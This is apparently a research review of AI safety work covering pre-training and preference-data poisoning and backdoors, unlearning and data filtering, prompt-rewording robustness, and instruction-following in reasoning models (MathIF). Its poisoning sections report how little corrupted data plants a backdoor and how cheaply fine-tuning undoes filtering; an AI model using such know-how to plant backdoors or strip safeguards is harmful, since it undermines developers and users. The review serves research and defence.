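If this holds generally, a large dataset offers no protection and gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned data. But Souly and colleagues didn't test preference learning or check whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor.

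The share does seem to matter for a different sort of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training text is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

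with values of $C$ and $a$ that rose with model size. The two findings are compatible. Clean documents don't contain an attacker's trigger, so they do little to contradict what the poisoned ones teach about it, whereas they constantly counteract a general decline in quality.

Estimates still differ widely on how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt preference learning. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that worked by altering 0.5% or even 0.3% of the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) places *PoisonBench* among the experimental demonstrations, and also cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add new pairs may need a large number of them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), altering 10% of the pairs produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in only 30% of cases for one model and 7% for another.

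Both of those models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in almost all of the poisoned training pairs, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote. This may be because DPO can reduce its loss just by making the losing answer less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer. A result in *PoisonBench* fits this explanation: moving the content injection attack to the supervised fine-tuning stage increased its average success on Phi-2 from 3.59% to 86.40%.

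Preference poisoning also works on models that take both images and text. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the effect persisted through five passes over a dataset with 8% of the pairs altered. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reasoning models are less exposed when a program grades their answers, because there are no outside preference labels to tamper with. This protection covers only tasks with answers a program can check.

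### The case against relying on unlearning

Barez and colleagues considered whether unlearning could make AI systems safer, for example by removing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The developer supplies examples of what the model should forget. Ideally, the model then shows no trace of that knowledge or behaviour and performs as well as before on everything else.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted text, whereas ordinary training lowers it. This tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Representation misdirection trains the model so that unwanted text produces something close to random noise in its internal layers. A third method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model's parameters.

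According to the paper's contribution statement, Barez conceived and led the project and wrote most of the text. Fu and Ameya Prabhu "made substantial contributions to sections 2 and 3" and edited the manuscript extensively. Section 2 covers possible uses of unlearning, section 3 covers methods and evaluation, and section 4 contains most of the argument about open problems. Some of the methods in section 3 are close to Fu's earlier work. Subtracting a difference in parameters is related to model merging, and the section also mentions contrastive decoding, the basis of Fu's method for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Fu may well have written those parts, but the contribution statement doesn't specify who did.

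Section 3 has five dimensions for evaluating an unlearning method:

| Dimension | What to check |
|---|---|
| Generalisability | Whether the model has also forgotten the material in other wordings |
| Locality | Whether its harmless abilities are intact |
| Efficiency and resources | Whether the method works with limited time and computing power |
| Robustness to adversarial attack | Whether an attacker can still identify or reconstruct the training data |
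| Robustness to relearning | Whether the forgotten knowledge is hard to restore |

Barez and colleagues argue that passing simple tests of this kind isn't enough when safety depends on the result. A model that fails to answer a question may still have the knowledge. Other prompts, an analysis of its internal workings or a little fine-tuning can reveal it.

Barez and colleagues' deeper objection is that a capability is more than a list of facts. A model that has forgotten one way of making a dangerous chemical might work out another from the general chemistry it still knows. Removing the general chemistry as well would make the model useless to chemists. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use in this way, and some of it supports safety. A model that no longer understands software vulnerabilities may be worse at recognising and avoiding them. They also doubt that a developer can correct a model's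 values by removing particular knowledge, because values depend on so much of what the model has learned.

They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since the developer knows exactly which data to remove. But the law treats deletion as all or nothing, and existing checks can only show that the data is probably gone.

The paper has no experiments of its own. It cites several studies that had already shown that fine-tuning restores forgotten knowledge, but it relies more on hypothetical examples for its claim that models can rebuild dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge.

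### Tests of the argument since 2025

Relearning remains a problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data tended to restore the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. The reasoning behind filtering data before pre-training, instead of unlearning afterwards, is that a model never trained on the material should have nothing to restore.

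*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of 6.9 billion parameters. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal also co-wrote the unlearning paper. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The resulting models did badly on questions about such threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant biology papers, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

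This is good news about dual-use knowledge, since filtering removed it more cleanly than Barez and colleagues' argument might suggest. The models also didn't infer the missing facts from the biology they still knew. But the tests were multiple-choice questions given to fairly weak models, so they don't show whether a capable model could rebuild a dangerous skill. When given a passage containing the answer, the models used it easily. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their view fits the doubts in the unlearning paper about correcting values.

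More direct evidence of rebuilding comes from protein models, which train on amino acid sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed all viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered models (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%), so they had learned part of the skill from harmless data. Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins.

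The filtering was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of computing time, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the real obstacle, because the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

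The most durable results so far come from combining filtering with gradient ascent, the crudest of the unlearning methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring their one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after unlearning at the end of pre-training. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in this one.

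Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, so the protection is stronger but can still be overcome. The model also got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Its loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for unlearning after pre-training.

Barez and colleagues thought privacy was the most promising use of unlearning. However, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers could infer what a developer had removed by comparing the model from before unlearning with the version from after it. A company that deletes someone's data this way would also have to keep the old model out of attackers' reach, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

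## Reworded prompts and instruction-following in reasoning models

A model can be unreliable even when nobody has tampered with its training data. It may answer a question well but a reworded version badly, or solve a problem but ignore the format the user asked for. Fu was first author of a 2025 paper on each failure. Fu and Barez wrote the paper on rewording during Fu's Oxford internship. Fu wrote the one on format and other constraints with researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

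### Which rewordings go wrong

Fu and Barez used RobustAlpaca, an existing benchmark with 100 user requests and ten rewordings of each. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and human annotators checked them. When Llama-2-13b-chat answered all the versions, a reward model sometimes scored the best answer to a request twice as high as the worst.

It is hard to tell in advance which wording will do badly. The worst one differs from model to model, and earlier researchers had found that obvious signals, such as how improbable a wording looks to the model, don't reveal it. Fu and Barez looked inside the model instead. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. They took the point for the last token of each request, halfway through the model's 40 layers, and measured the distance between the original request and its worst rewording.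 The larger this distance, the more the answer tended to suffer, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36. (Spearman's measure compares two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

The correlation of 0.36 is weak, since distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rankings (0.36 squared). Fu and Barez also found that the worst rewordings were further from the original than rewordings typically were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the rewordings and not the originals, so even a harmless rewording might be closer to the other rewordings than to the original. It would be better to compare the worst rewording's distance from the original with the other nine rewordings' distances from it.

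### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez's remedy, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), builds on latent adversarial training. Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs it handles worst. Searching for such inputs as text is slow, so the latent version adds a shift $\delta$ to the numbers inside the model. If $J_0$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a good answer and $J_\delta$ is the loss with the shift in place, latent adversarial training solves

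$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J_\delta\Big]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging shift within a size limit, and the outer part trains the model to give the good answer despite that shift. Other researchers had used this method against backdoors and against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

The size limit doesn't ensure that the shifted request still means the same thing. Fu and Barez therefore swapped the two quantities in the inner loop, so that it makes the shift as large as possible while limiting the change in the loss:

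$$\max_{\delta(x)} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert J_{\delta(x)} - J_0 \rvert \le \epsilon$$

A genuine rewording usually changes the loss very little. A large shift that also leaves the loss almost unchanged should therefore act like a drastic rewording with the same meaning. The outer loop then freezes the shift and trains the model under it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, J_{\delta(x)}$$

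The inner loop enforces the limit by subtracting a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 1.20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. A shift that raises the loss to 1.22 is within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and the shift can grow more freely. If the loss reaches 1.30, $\lambda$ rises and the next steps put more weight on bringing the loss back down. For each example, the full method chooses at random between this procedure and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It needs no reworded training data and doesn't slow the finished model down.

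However, the inner loop accepts a shift only if the loss on the good answer barely changes, which means the model already handles that shift. This limit may exclude the rewordings that matter, which are the ones the model handles badly.

The search also seems to have stopped early. The shifts grew at about the same rate through all eight steps whatever the limit, and $\lambda$ kept falling under the loosest limit, a sign that the shifts still had room to grow. They stayed below about 0.4, while real rewordings were roughly 10 to 35 apart. Those distances come from a different model, so the scales may not match, but the gap is very large.

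### Gains of half a request

For the main test, Fu and Barez fine-tuned models with and without LAP. GPT-4o-mini then estimated the probability that each of the models' answers was better than GPT-4's answer to the original request. The worst-case win rate is the lowest of these probabilities among the rewordings of each request, averaged over all requests.

| Model | Requests | Worst case, ordinary fine-tuning | Worst case, LAP | Average, ordinary fine-tuning | Average, LAP |
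|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 100 | 1.44 | 1.99 | 15.39 | 15.48 |
| Mistral-7b | 100 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 12.62 | 14.05 |
| Llama-2-13b | 40 | 0.04 | 4.01 | 13.24 | 14.08 |

These are the worst-case gains of 0.5 to 4 points that Fu and Barez report. The smallest amounts to one more win in every 200 requests. The largest comes from a random sample of only 40 requests, where four points is 1.6 requests. Simpler methods did better than LAP in the worst case on two of the three models. Training Llama-3-8b to give consistent answers to reworded requests brought its worst-case win rate to 3.09, and just adding reworded requests to Mistral-7b's training data brought that model's to 1.64. LAP also lowered Llama-3-8b's win rate on the original wordings from 15.06 to 12.56.

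The results are also noisy. In a second experiment, which tested the effect of removing parts of the method, the full version of LAP had a worst-case score of 4.98 on Llama-3-8b. That is three points higher than in the main test, which apparently used the same model and benchmark, and the difference is over five times the gain from LAP.

The scores may also depend on the choice of judge. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same answers, and the choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but those models were mostly much further apart than the ones here. Worst-case scores are also especially sensitive to judging mistakes, because one harsh judgment out of ten is enough to set the score for a request.

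Applying DPO after LAP gave the most promising result: Llama-3-8b's average win rate was 31.53, compared with 24.61 for DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. The worst case improved only from 4.83 to 5.12. The method didn't noticeably harm the models' general knowledge or reasoning.

Rewording remained a problem after this paper. Liang, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a method for finding simple rephrasings that make a model answer wrongly. It often found one, for both commercial and open models. Making the question slightly longer or more detailed was often enough to cause a wrong answer.

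### MathIF

Fu and colleagues posted *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* in May 2025, and Fu and colleagues presented it at ACL, a language technology conference, in July 2026. (The same Shanghai collaboration also produced Aggregation Fine-Tuning, a method for raising capability that trains a model to combine several draft answers into a better one, which the ACL Anthology lists in the Findings of ACL 2026 with Fu as third of six authors.)

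Reasoning models did worse on two general tests of instruction-following than ordinary chat models built from the same base. Those tests contain little mathematics, which reasoning models mostly train on, so the unfamiliar subject matter might have explained the gap. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, a benchmark that adds constraints to mathematics problems.

The benchmark has 420 problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The 15 constraints cover length, language and keywords, format, and how an answer must begin or end. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. A program checks every constraint, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge.

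For a problem with $n$ constraints, let $I_i$ be 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise. Hard and soft accuracy are

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i, \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

Suppose the user asks for an answer that is under 500 words, has no commas and ends with "Any other questions?", and the model leaves out only the ending. Hard accuracy is $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$ and soft accuracy is $2/3 \approx 0.67$. Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right.

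Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The table has some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Problems solved without constraints | Problems solved with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 72.62 | 70.00 |
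| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 71.19 | 54.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 35.52 | 65.48 | 67.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.62 | 21.39 | 44.05 | 44.29 |

The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only half the problems. The 4B Qwen3 model beat a 70B DeepSeek model, so larger models weren't always better at following constraints. Adding constraints also made nearly every model worse at the mathematics.

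Fu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off in which models that reason better often follow instructions less well, but their table doesn't show this across models. The correlation between solving the math problems without constraints and meeting the constraints is about +0.77, so the models that were better at math mostly also followed instructions better.

Another of their arguments has a similar weakness. They sorted four models' answers by whether the solution was correct and whether it met the constraints, and found that few answers did both. But few would do both even if the two were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and met the constraints on 28%, so by chance about 9% of its answers would do both, 23% would only solve the problem and 19% would only meet the constraints. Experiments that changed one model at a time give better evidence for a trade-off.

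### Reasoning training and longer chains of thought

In the training experiments, Fu and colleagues gave four base models different kinds of reasoning training on mathematics problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Hard accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
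| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a format bonus | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The model became much better at mathematics but about half as likely to meet all the constraints. The other three models initially met all the constraints on around 10% of problems and lost at most about two percentage points, or nine problems, so most of the evidence comes from the first model.

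None of the training rewarded a model for following a user's constraint. The format bonus was just a small reward for using the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. Trained with this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.4 points of hard accuracy while its mathematics score nearly doubled.

Longer chains of thought also went with lower accuracy on the constraints. That could be because harder problems lead to longer reasoning, so Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning themselves by adding the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop thinking. Soft accuracy on the easiest problems fell steadily as they did this more often. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, another of Fu's papers with Barez, found that very long reasoning can also weaken a model's refusals.

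Fu and colleagues then trained the same small model with different caps on response length. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.14 to 19.05, but the mathematics score fell from 36.13 to 28.73. With a cap of 8,000, hard accuracy fell to 14.29 and the mathematics score rose to 39.82. A cap of 4,000 gave the best mathematics score, 40.03, and a hard accuracy of 16.91. The mathematics score therefore rose by almost four points, while the drop in hard accuracy was equivalent to only one problem in MathIF.

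The other remedy was to repeat the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.81 to 59.29 but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.00% to 63.81%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than a point, while its share of solved problems fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer, so the model pays less attention to the instruction. The gain from repeating the constraints is consistent with this explanation, but a reminder might help even when the instruction is close to the answer. Xu and colleagues found that models were no more likely to break a constraint given at the start of a conversation than one given just before the final answer, at least in conversations of four to ten user turns. Distance alone therefore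 doesn't seem to be enough to make a model neglect an instruction.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning and instruction-following inevitably compete by training several models for both. It used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for meeting constraints on some tasks and for correct answers to mathematics and science problems on others. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had a hard accuracy of 26.43 on MathIF. After training, its score on IFEval, a general test of instruction-following, rose from 61.7 to 71.7, while its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0. Its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell slightly, by 1.3 and 2.7 points. The result strongly suggests that most of the trade-off comes from what developers choose to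 reward.

*ReasonIF*, a benchmark published by Kwon, Zhu and colleagues in October 2025, shows a similar but larger effect. It tested whether six open models could follow instructions within the chain of thought itself, such as reasoning in French or without commas. The models complied in 15.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the main response. None of them reasoned in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when asked. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, since reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and developers pay little attention to the reasoning.

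Fine-tuning on 238 examples of compliant reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.11 to 0.27 and lowered its accuracy on the problems from 0.77 to 0.73. With 715 more examples, the score reached 0.44 and accuracy fell to 0.68. Kwon and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to overfitting, because the examples were unlike the test problems. That is plausible, but their experiment can't rule out a real conflict between compliance and accuracy. In later work by other researchers, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) used MathIF to test how well models follow instructions in both their reasoning and their final answers.

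Some interference also occurs without reasoning training. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that adding instructions made models, including ordinary chat models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worse at the task. The drop in solved problems on MathIF is therefore weak evidence of a flaw specific to reasoning models.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same models and comparing their IFEval scores. Thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised those of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and did not change the score of a fourth Hunyuan model. Although these average changes were small, 10 to 24% of the prompts switched between pass and fail.

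Thinking helped models follow constraints that require planning, such as those on the structure of a whole answer, but made them worse at constraints that demand an exact form, where one stray character is a failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern could have been due to chance, but it then held for all four Hunyuan models. Much of the harm to exact form came from changes in the length of the final answer. In comparisons between answers of similar length, the Qwen3 models' loss fell from 8.5 points to about 2.

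Reasoning has clearly helped newer models on harder tests. Xu and colleagues gave models conversations with up to three checkable constraints. With thinking turned on, Qwen3.5 27B met every constraint in 37.6% of tasks, up from 22.3% without it, and more reasoning effort also helped GPT-OSS-120B. MathIF would lead one to expect the opposite. The difference may be that these tasks aren't mathematics problems, so the model can use its reasoning on the constraints instead of on a proof or calculation.

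The newer models still often fail to follow several constraints at once. The best of the 14 that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in 48.4% of tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, the success rate was 33.4% on tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each constraint was about as easy to meet when there were more of them, but the models had more chances to miss one. Soft accuracy on MathIF likewise held steady or rose as Fu and colleagues added constraints, while hard accuracy fell.
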